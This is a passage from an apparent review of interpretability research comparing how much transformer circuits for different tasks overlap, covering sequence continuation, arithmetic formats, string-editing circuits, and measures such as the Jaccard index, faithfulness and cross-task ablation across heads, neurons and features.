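A fourth task falls in between. To complete "The capital of France is", the model uses early MLP blocks to build up information about France, and then mover heads to extract the capital. The names and colours tasks also use four of the seven mover heads, but none of the other components in the 16-component circuit. The sharing is therefore concentrated in the last step, where the model copies the answer. A single percentage for each pair of circuits would not show this. People would hardly mention copying if they were asked what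 recalling a capital involves.

Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured objects task because they had studied it before and noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as the names task. The 78% figure therefore shows that heavy reuse can happen, but it is a poor guide to how much two arbitrary tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes, from this work and a later test of the names circuit on variants of its prompts, that researchers should not presume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

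### Continuing a sequence

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for shared circuits in tasks that are more alike. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. A months prompt might state that three people were born in February, March and April, then leave the fourth person's month blank. The digits version used the same sentence with 2, 3 and 4. They paired each prompt with one that replaced the sequence with random items of the same type, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4".

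They found a group of heads that matters across the tasks. The table shows how much performance falls when they remove each head from the circuit for a task. Head 7.11 is head 11 in layer 7, counting from zero.

| Head | Apparent role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| 1.5 | Links items of the same type | −28% | −19% | – |
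| 4.4 | Links items that are in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | Passes the sequence to the last position | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | Promotes the next item | −35% | −28% | −43% |

The evidence for the role of head 4.4 comes from a prompt that contained months in order and digits out of order. It linked the months to each other but did not link the digits, whereas head 1.5 linked both. The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next item. Removing it cut performance by more than 90%, and the model's provisional answer usually changed from the last item to the next one only after this block.

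The tasks also share head 0.1, which has the largest effect of any head on digits and number words. Lan and colleagues think it responds to the repeated wording of their prompts, which is the same in all three tasks, rather than to the sequences.

Head 9.1 is a better candidate for a shared step. Its output for a number usually favours the next number, but its output for a month does not favour the next month, though it sometimes favours the next rank, such as "third" for February. The head seems to work with positions in an order, so other parts of the model would have to convert a position into the name of a month.

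The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks while disabling the rest of the model. A score of 100% means the circuit does as well as the full model.

| Circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Mary and John | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The sharing is lopsided. The number-words circuit contains almost all of the digits circuit and works well on all three tasks, while the months circuit works well only on months. The Mary-and-John circuit fails on all three, even though it includes head 0.1 and every MLP block in the model. The MLP block in layer 9 therefore can't continue a sequence unless the right heads supply its input.

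"Counting" is a reasonable everyday name for the shared step, since people count through the months as they do through numbers. "Continuing a sequence" would be too broad, because Lan and colleagues found that decreasing sequences and the alphabet differed from the three main tasks more than they resembled them. People would put reciting the alphabet and listing the months in the same category, but GPT-2 Small's circuits for these two tasks overlap less than its circuits for the three main tasks.

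They found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model with 1,024 heads, and tested whether these also matter for arithmetic. Disabling any one of the three sequence circuits, each with 80 to 90 heads, made the model fail on 98–100% of the two-digit additions it could otherwise do and 92–96% of the subtractions. Disabling 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions.

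These results suggest that counting and arithmetic share parts, but disabling random heads is a weak control. Most random heads matter little for any task, while a circuit of 80 heads probably includes some that every task needs. A fairer comparison would disable an equally large circuit for an unrelated task. Disabling the three most important sequence heads is a more precise test, and its effects were smaller. On questions such as which month comes nine months after April, the model failed on 37% of prompts with those heads disabled, compared with 13% when three random heads were disabled.

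### The same sum in digits and words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between how models process digits and number words varies a great deal, although Lan and colleagues' results might suggest that models process both in much the same way. The study tested 13 newer models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on sums such as "44 + 22 =" and the same sums in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian.

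For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, pairing each sum with a version that swapped plus and minus. Because the models often got the worded sums wrong, the researchers measured each neuron's effect on the model's own answers, right or wrong. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one of them. The overlap with the digits circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. These values are low, but higher than the roughly 0.005 expected from random selections.

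Models whose English and digits circuits overlapped more were also better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. On individual problems, 12 of the 13 models relied more on the digits circuit for the sums in English they got right than for those they got wrong. When a model barely used that circuit, it almost always failed, but using it did not guarantee a right answer.

People would call all four versions addition and subtraction, and would expect someone who can do one to do the others in any language that person knows. In these models, whether that category matches a shared circuit depends on the model, the language and the particular sum. The researchers caution that they measured only which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute.

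Tasks can also share a small core of neurons when their overall overlap is low. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the overlap between all three formats is greatest among a small set of highly ranked neurons and falls as the researchers include lower-ranked ones.

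### Addition where nobody would expect it

By contrast, the word "addition" very accurately describes the step performed by the feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most people would not use it for some of the tasks that rely on that step. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for "36+59=", the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. The feature belongs to the second path and acts like an entry in a memorised addition table.

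Besides the references to the journal *Polymer*, they found the feature active in two tables that contain no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, a period begins at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45.
- In a table of business costs, the figure rises by about $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.

They traced the steps for the *Polymer* reference in more detail. Five of the features the model uses for plain sums reappear, along with others that represent when the journal began. Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it also weakened the later features for the sum, and together these effects changed the prediction.

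The evidence is weaker for the two tables because the researchers describe no intervention. They report only that the feature is active and that addition would explain the next number.

The *Polymer* case nevertheless shows that an everyday category can correctly describe a part of a model but be a poor guide to where the model uses that part. Someone who looked for addition only in prompts with plus signs would miss this use. It remains unexplained how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition and how it identifies which numbers to add.

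### The same tasks in other models

Most of this evidence comes from the smaller GPT-2 models, and it isn't clear whether tasks would share the same heads in other models. In a preliminary check of two larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the output in the names task with the top ten in the colours task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top heads for names still acted as mover or negative mover heads in the colours task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may share a type of step but rely most on different heads.

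Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found larger differences in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu picked out groups of heads by where they attend, then disabled each group and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. On the names task, each model depended most on a different group:

- In Pythia 1B, disabling heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. Disabling the apparent mover heads raised it by 7.
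- In OLMo 1B, disabling inhibition heads had the largest effect, a fall of 32 points.
- In OLMoE, disabling mover heads had the largest effect, a fall of 18 points.

Pythia seems to have a second route to the answer that resembles the mechanism in GPT-2. When Xu disabled the apparent mover heads and inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to prefer the wrong name. However, Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, which conflicts with earlier studies that found a working circuit for the task in that model. The conflict may reflect a difference in set-up, but it is a reason for caution about Xu's results.

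Xu ran three other tasks: greater-than, continuing a sequence, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. In OLMoE, the previous-token heads mattered most for all three. Disabling them cut accuracy by 6 points on greater-than, 58 on continuing a sequence, and 38 on recall, but raised it by 26 points on the names task, so not every task needs these heads.

The grouping is therefore quite different from the one in GPT-2 Medium. The city task closely resembles coloured objects, because both require the model to find the item that goes with another and copy it. In GPT-2 Medium, coloured objects shares most of its heads with the names task and few with greater-than. In OLMoE, the city task and greater-than depend most on the same heads, while the names task depends on others. All three of the grouped tasks may require looking back one token, but no everyday category would group them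 for that reason.

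## Measuring how much two circuits overlap

The 78% that Merullo and colleagues report for the names and colours tasks is a Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For circuits A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 if the circuits share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Many papers call it intersection over union, or IoU.

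Suppose a model has 10,000 parts, and its circuits for subject-verb agreement and addition contain 100 parts each. If the circuits share 20 parts, they contain 180 different parts between them, so J = 20/180, or about 0.11. This is far more overlap than chance would produce. Two random sets of 100 parts would share only one part on average, because each part of one set has a 1% chance of belonging to the other. J would then be about 1/199, or 0.005.

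### The chance level and the cut-off

The same reasoning works for any size. If each circuit contains a proportion p of the model's N parts, random circuits share p²N parts on average and contain 2pN − p²N between them. Dividing one by the other gives

J by chance = p / (2 − p)

For circuits of different sizes, p₁ and p₂, the chance level is p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues prove this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (2019), written for ecologists testing whether two species tend to live on the same islands. They suggest subtracting the chance level from the observed index, so that a positive result means more overlap than expected and a negative one means less.

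Hanna and colleagues instead test whether an overlap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. They use the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random circuits of the same sizes share at least as many parts as the observed pair. In the example above, random circuits would share five or more parts only about 0.3% of the time. Five shared parts would therefore pass a strict significance test, even though the overlap would be very small (J = 0.03).

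The chance level rises with p, so overlap tends to rise as researchers loosen the cut-off and admit more parts. If they admitted every part, all circuits would be identical. The table shows this effect in counts from Li and Subramani, comparing their addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B with the circuits for the five other tasks. The parts are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the last two columns are calculated from the average counts and the cut-offs.

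| Cut-off | Shared parts | Only in addition | Only in the other task | J | J by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 26 | 31 | 32 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Top 20% | 68 | 59 | 64 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Top 30% | 139 | 68 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

More than half of the rise in J from 0.29 to 0.50 is what one would expect from the larger circuits alone.

The index can fall as the circuits grow. If two tasks share their ten most important parts but little else, J is 1 for circuits of ten parts, falls as more parts are added, then rises back to 1 when the circuits include the whole model. Measuring J at a single cut-off can miss a small shared core, such as the one that different formats of arithmetic share.

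Another problem is that J can be low even when a large circuit contains all of a smaller one. If a circuit of 100 parts lies entirely inside a circuit of 400, J is only 0.25. Some researchers therefore also compute the intersection over minimum, which is the number of shared parts divided by the size of the smaller circuit. In this example it is 1.

### Why equal likelihood is too easy a test

Of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, 29 are in the names circuit and 28 are in the colours circuit. The two circuits share 25 heads. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two, which gives a J of about 0.04.

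But this calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is far from true. Some heads do little on most prompts, while others, such as induction heads, contribute to many tasks. If all circuits draw from a small fraction of the 384 heads, any pair of circuits will share more than two heads. The overlap of about 10% between the greater-than and colours circuits is a more realistic baseline than 4%. The 78% overlap is well above both, though the 10% baseline comes from only one unrelated task.

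The problem is worse for circuits that mix heads with MLP blocks. Li and Subramani report that MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A model of that size has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads. If all components were equally likely, two circuits of 60 components would have a J of about 0.04 by chance. If each circuit instead had 24 MLP blocks and 36 heads, chosen at random, the two would share about 21 blocks and two heads, and J would be about 0.23. Most of the 0.29 in the first row of the table could therefore come from this preference for MLP blocks. A fair random baseline should match the circuit's mix of components as well as its size.

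It also helps to know how much two circuits for the *same* task overlap. If repeating the search on one task gives a J of 0.9, then a J of 0.4 between two tasks suggests real differences, but if repeating it gives only 0.45, the tasks may be as similar as the method can detect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that rate text, checks this by finding a separate circuit on each half of a task's examples. In one model, Gemma-3-12B, the circuits from the two halves overlapped at least as much as circuits for different rating tasks did.

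Other results suggest that overlap can be low even between circuits for the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task and compared the top 5% of edges for each version. Average overlap between versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what they varied. In Li and Subramani's results, changing the method made more difference than changing the task. Circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had a J of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a J of 0.56.

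### Running one task on another task's circuit

The Jaccard index gives every part the same weight, whether the model could manage without it or not. Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do. The usual formula is

F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on the ordinary prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and b′ is its score on the paired prompts, such as "The key on the cabinet". The score m comes from running the ordinary prompts while every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the paired prompt.

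Hanna and colleagues report probability differences of b = 0.16 and b′ = −0.16 for agreement in GPT-2 small. A circuit that scored 0.12 would have a faithfulness of 0.28/0.32, or about 0.88.

Faithfulness is not a percentage of anything, so it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1:

- A circuit that scored −0.20 would have a faithfulness of −0.13. It would favour "is" after "The keys" even more strongly than the full model does after "The key".
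- A circuit that scored 0.20 would have a faithfulness of 1.13. This can happen if the circuit leaves out parts that normally push towards the wrong verb.

Dividing by a very small number can also produce extreme values. Kisako and colleagues warn that scores become inflated when b and b′ are close. They calculate F for each pair of prompts and then average, so a few pairs with extreme scores can change the result a lot. If 99 pairs have a faithfulness of 0.5 and one has a faithfulness of 100 because its two baselines are nearly equal, the average is about 1.5.

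Cross-task faithfulness applies the same formula to a circuit from a different task. To test the addition circuit on agreement, the researcher runs the agreement prompts, leaves the connections in the addition circuit alone, and sets all the others to their values on the paired agreement prompt. The addition task determines only which connections are left alone. Kisako and colleagues then divide the result by the faithfulness of the agreement circuit on its own task. If the agreement circuit scores 0.85 on the agreement task and the addition circuit scores 0.17, the adjusted score is 0.20.

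Cut-offs affect this measure too, since a large enough circuit will support any task. Kisako and colleagues found that a circuit for spelling out sums could also do a fair amount of arithmetic when they fixed its size at 2.5% of the model's edges. The transfer weakened when they kept only as many edges as spelling required, and they suggest that the fixed-size circuit included extra edges. Comparing each circuit with a random set of edges of the same size, as *Judge Circuits* does for faithfulness within a task, would help separate real transfer from the effect of size.

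### Disabling another task's circuit

Cross-task ablation reverses the test. The researcher disables the circuit for task B, leaves the rest of the model working, and measures how much accuracy on task A drops:

Δ(A, B) = accuracy on A with the full model − accuracy on A without B's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether task B's circuit is enough to perform task A, and ablation tests whether the model needs that circuit for task A. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the agreement task depends on three heads in sequence, and the addition circuit includes only two of them. Running agreement on the addition circuit alone will fail because the third head is missing, so cross-task faithfulness will be near zero. Disabling the addition circuit will also make agreement fail, so ablation shows that the tasks depend on common parts, which the faithfulness score misses.

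The opposite can happen if the model has backup heads. The addition circuit might contain everything needed for agreement, but disabling it might do little harm to agreement because other heads take over.

A drop in accuracy on task A does not prove that B's circuit has any special connection with A, so Li and Subramani compare it with the drop from disabling A's own circuit. Their specificity gap is the difference between the drop from disabling a task's own circuit and the average drop from disabling other tasks' circuits.

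### When structure and function disagree

The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, but transfer can differ by direction. The circuit for one task may support a second task even though the second task's circuit does not support the first. The simplest reason is that the first circuit contains the second. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied language models trained on protein sequences and found that the circuit for completing inexact repeats contained most of the circuits for simpler repeats. When the researchers used it on identical repeats, its faithfulness was above 1.

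Hanna and colleagues pointed out this disagreement between structure and function in 2024. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, and then compared these circuits. Six were for the tasks they had used to test EAP-IG. The other three were for two variants of greater-than, one about prices and one about number sequences, and for naming a country's capital.

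Every pair of circuits shared some components, with a J of at least about 0.25. Edge overlap was usually much lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15, since two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently. The greater-than variants overlapped heavily by both measures and transferred well to each other, as did the tasks of naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

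Naming the country for a capital and naming the category for a word, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", both require the model to retrieve a property of a word. The components of their circuits had a J of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains some of the difference. The price and sequence variants of greater-than had a similar J, 0.64, but their circuits transferred well in both directions.

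Across all pairs, overlap and transfer were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. But the extremes produce a high correlation by themselves, because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely support each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits always do. At intermediate levels of overlap, where most of the interesting questions lie, overlap predicted transfer poorly.

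Part of the reason is that a few connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter far more than the rest. Within a single task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit from plain attribution patching that included at least 90% of the components in the published Mary-and-John circuit, and found that its faithfulness was zero. Conversely, Kisako and colleagues caution that circuits with little overlap may still depend on a small set of important shared edges.

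Hanna and colleagues also tried a directional measure of overlap, the proportion of one circuit's parts that the other contains. It captured the broad reach of the category circuit but overstated how much this circuit had in common with the greater-than circuit. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

### Ten ways to edit a string

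It is often unclear how much circuitry two language tasks ought to share. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided some of this uncertainty by training a small transformer of 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. Given A B C, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C, and "reverse" returns C B A. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. Four more operations take two strings and join them in either order or delete one.

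They found a circuit for each operation by training a mask over the individual numbers that the attention and MLP blocks output. The training rewarded masks that kept the model's answers the same while switching off as many numbers as possible. They replaced each switched-off number with its average on the circuit's own task. The circuits contained between 13% of the numbers, for copy, and 39%, for prepend, which joins two strings in reverse order.

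Most pairs of circuits had a J between 0.20 and 0.30. The table shows some of the most closely related operations. Chance levels are approximate and assume all parts are equally likely. The last two columns give the proportion of strings each circuit edits exactly right when it performs the other operation in the pair.

| Operations | J | J by chance | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task |
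|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 0.09 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 0.07 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap, reverse | 0.42 | 0.09 | 27% | 1% |
| Prepend, append | 0.46 | 0.22 | 64% | 0% |
| Remove first, remove second | 0.27 | 0.11 | 55% | 0% |

Overlap does not predict transfer between these circuits. The swap and reverse circuits overlap more than the repeat and copy circuits do, but the swap circuit reverses only about a quarter of the strings, while the repeat circuit copies almost perfectly. Transfer also goes almost entirely one way, although the overlap is the same in both directions.

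Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but by their own figures only 42% of it belongs to the repeat circuit. The repeat circuit must therefore do much of its copying with other parts, rather than using the copy circuit twice. Their procedure may understate transfer. When they test the copy circuit on repeat, they hold the disabled parts at their average values for copying, which may push the model towards copying. Kisako and colleagues avoid this by taking the values from the task they are testing.

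The circuit found depends on the value used to replace disabled parts. Retraining the mask with a different random seed gave the same circuit, but replacing disabled parts with zero instead of an average gave quite a different one. The two versions of the copy circuit had a J of 0.19, lower than the 0.39 between copy and echo in the table.

The study also shows that faithfulness can be misleading when tasks have similar answers. Mondorf and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities match the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, but copying and swapping give the same output everywhere except at the ends of the string. At the positions where the right answers differ, the circuit scored 0.01 because it was still copying.

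In a final experiment, the researchers combined pairs of circuits by taking every part that belonged to either one. The repeat circuit performed echo correctly on 6% of strings and the reverse circuit on none, but their combination succeeded on 78%. On shift, the swap circuit alone was 7% accurate and the reverse circuit 0%, while their combination reached 33%. However, the combination of repeat and reverse reversed only 10% of strings correctly, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone.

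Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity, in which the model builds complex operations out of reusable pieces. The gain on echo is hard to dismiss, but it is not obvious why adding a circuit for reversing should help a model repeat the last symbol. The researchers suggest that the added parts shift the model's activations towards those for another task it can already do. If so, the combination could be useful without being a set of working modules. Adding the same number of parts from outside the reverse circuit would be a helpful comparison.

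### Which measure fits which claim

The Jaccard index is a reasonable start for showing that two tasks depend on some of the same parts, provided that researchers compare it with a realistic chance level and with the overlap between repeated searches on one task. Cross-task ablation is stronger evidence because it tests whether the model needs those parts for both tasks.

None of these measures can show that the shared parts do the same job. Cross-task faithfulness comes closest, since it shows that one circuit can support two behaviours. But the repeat circuit could copy strings in a different way from the copy circuit. Settling this requires experiments on the shared parts.

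To test whether sharing follows human categories, researchers have to compare many pairs of tasks, and averages alone can be misleading. Take the earlier example of two grammar tasks and two arithmetic tasks, where one task in each category involves counting. Suppose J is 0.30 for the grammar pair and 0.28 for the arithmetic pair. Between the categories, J is 0.45 for the two counting tasks and 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for the other pairs. The two counting circuits are the most similar, even though they come from different categories. The averages hide this, because J averages 0.29 within categories and about 0.20 between them, which seems to support the division into grammar and arithmetic.

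## Heads, neurons or features: how the unit changes the answer

The result for a pair of tasks also depends on whether the researcher counts components or neurons. Li and Subramani measured how much this matters on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions. They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching to find circuits for each task in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, once with components and once with neurons.

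The researchers checked whether each task's circuit was consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across individual examples of its task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on its task more than removing another task's circuit does.

### Consistent components, specific neurons

Many studies average each part's score over all the prompts and then choose a circuit. Li and Subramani instead choose a separate circuit Cᵢ for each of 1,000 prompts, normally the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit S contains the parts that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. Their reuse score is the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to S:

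Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 15 of them belong to S on average, reuse is 75%.

The specificity gap is measured in percentage points of accuracy. If accuracy on addition falls by 80 points when its own circuit is removed, and by an average of 50 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap for addition is 30 points.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
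|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components or neurons don't fit the phrase "the addition circuit", which suggests a set of parts that is both stable across prompts and specific to addition. Component circuits are similar from one sum to the next, but removing the one for addition hurts addition hardly more than removing the one for science questions does. Each task depends far more on its own circuit when the circuits are made of neurons, but most of the neurons that matter for one prompt don't matter for the next.

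A reuse score of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits. The few neurons that recur are also important. Averaged over models and tasks, disabling them removed 49% more of the models' original accuracy than disabling random neurons did.

The score is low partly because the cut-off admits so many neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% for a single sum is about 24,000 neurons, and at most about 850 of them belong to the addition circuit. Since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, most of the 24,000 may contribute little to the answer. A stricter cut-off helps only a little. At 1%, each sum has about 2,400 neurons and the addition circuit has about 350, so reuse still cannot exceed 15%.

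High consistency does not show that a model has learned a task, either. Li and Subramani also tracked a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Its component circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens and much less so later. Yet its accuracy on addition, colour questions and science questions stayed near chance for most of training, so the components that recurred while it couldn't do these tasks are unlikely to be the ones that solve them.

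### Why component circuits look alike

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components are in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the heads attend on 16 prompts per task. One head sends 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests that it is mostly idle. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in a sum, the "true" and "false" in a logical expression, or the names in the Mary-and-John task. Its behaviour on these three tasks could be described as finding the relevant words, but that description is too broad to count as an algorithm.

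They did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, but suggest that these blocks do work every task needs, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a more useful form.

The size of the component circuits is a more serious problem for the comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Disabling it removes more than 90% of the model's neurons, so it is no surprise that the other tasks fail too. Only two MLP blocks are outside the circuit, too few to form a random set with the same mix of components. The neuron circuits in this model contain, on average, less than 1% of its neurons.

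Some of the difference between gaps of 0.7 and 29.4 points therefore probably comes from how much of the model the researchers disabled, rather than from the unit. The gap for neurons falls to 18.1 points when they include the top 30% of neurons for each prompt, and the component circuit for addition becomes specific in most models when they keep only the top 1% of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, that smaller circuit has six components and shares about one with each of the other tasks' circuits.

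Addition is an exception at the 10% cut-off as well. Li and Subramani kept only components that appear in every prompt's circuit, then divided each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components. On most tasks, the shared components mattered most, and disabling the exclusive ones hurt other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to. Disabling the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to have components of its own, but the set includes only one arithmetic task, so the result can't show whether they serve arithmetic in general.

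The neuron circuits appear to fit human categories better. The easy and hard science questions have a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model, while no other pair exceeds 0.19. However, the two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark and have the same format, which may explain some of their overlap. Large differences in circuit size can also keep the index low for other pairs. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for hard science questions has 173 neurons and the one for colour questions has 6,874, so their index could not exceed 0.03. The ablation results are better evidence that these circuits differ.

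### Features in Gemma-2-2B

Researchers train features to stand for single concepts, often using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features from these networks. The table gives average reuse for neurons and features, and the range across tasks for components. The gaps are percentages of the model's original accuracy.

| Unit | Number in the model | Average circuit size | Reuse | Specificity gap |
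|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 23 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features did about as well as neurons while using only a tenth as many units, but they were only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave similar results on the three tasks the researchers checked.

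These results are preliminary. The autoencoders fail to capture 6% to 53% of the variation in the model's activations, depending on the layer. Disabling features leaves this remainder in place, so the test misses any part of a task's mechanism that lies in it.

Features help explain the Mary-and-John task, the main exception to the results for neurons. Disabling the task's neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. Disabling the 256 features that recur across its prompts in Gemma-2-2B also has no effect on accuracy, which stays at 100%. But disabling the top 10% of features for each individual prompt divides the probability of the right name by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the right name vary from prompt to prompt.

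### When two methods disagree about one task

Circuit overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. In Li and Subramani's results, the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for one task overlap less (0.23) than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). This weakens any claim that two tasks share an algorithm because their circuits overlap. If the EAP-IG circuits for addition and science questions share most of their components, for example, the model doesn't necessarily handle both in the same way. A simpler explanation is that EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks whatever the task, which makes all its circuits similar.

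The disagreement is only partly evidence that the parts themselves are uncertain, because the two methods estimate slightly different things in this study. Relevance patching takes its gradients on the paired prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a part, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts. EAP-IG also performed better on components. Disabling an EAP-IG circuit removed 56% more of the original accuracy than disabling a random set, compared with 11% for relevance patching.

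For neurons, the two methods perform much closer to each other, at 49% and 50%, but their circuits still have a Jaccard index of only 0.16. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore both be important for a task, and there is little reason to call either one *the* circuit.

An overlap between two tasks is more convincing if it is larger than the overlap with unrelated tasks under the same method, and if it also appears under another method. The overlap between the names and coloured-objects tasks in GPT-2 Medium meets the first condition. The comparison counted only heads, so a bias toward MLP blocks could not have inflated the overlap.

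Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading of their results, in which low specificity is a fault only if each task should have its own circuit. Training may instead favour general operations, such as retrieving a word from the prompt or linking a name to a property, that a model can apply in new situations. On this view, reuse is part of how models generalise, and the shared parts are worth studying in their own right.

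The study of sums written in digits and in words gives this reading some support, because models whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more also did better on the sums in words. But the two formats express the same calculation. Overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions is much weaker evidence of a general operation, particularly when the shared components are mostly whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani leave open whether high reuse on one task predicts success on related tasks.

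### The 2026 argument over neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons as too mixed to interpret. If these groups are right, researchers can compare tasks neuron by neuron without first training a second network.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated the wrong numbers as neurons. An MLP block computes a set of activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier studies used the entries of that output vector, which have no special status because the model could represent the same information along any set of directions. The activations before the mixing are more natural units, since each passes separately through a nonlinear function. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They were still somewhat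 larger than feature circuits when found with integrated gradients, but switching to relevance patching closed the gap.

They also used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to look for intermediate steps. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So individual neurons can play a consistent role across a task even if most of the neurons in the circuit vary from prompt to prompt. But because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, their selection shows only that some of the circuit is easy to interpret.

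In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of the apparent mixing arises because neurons come to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

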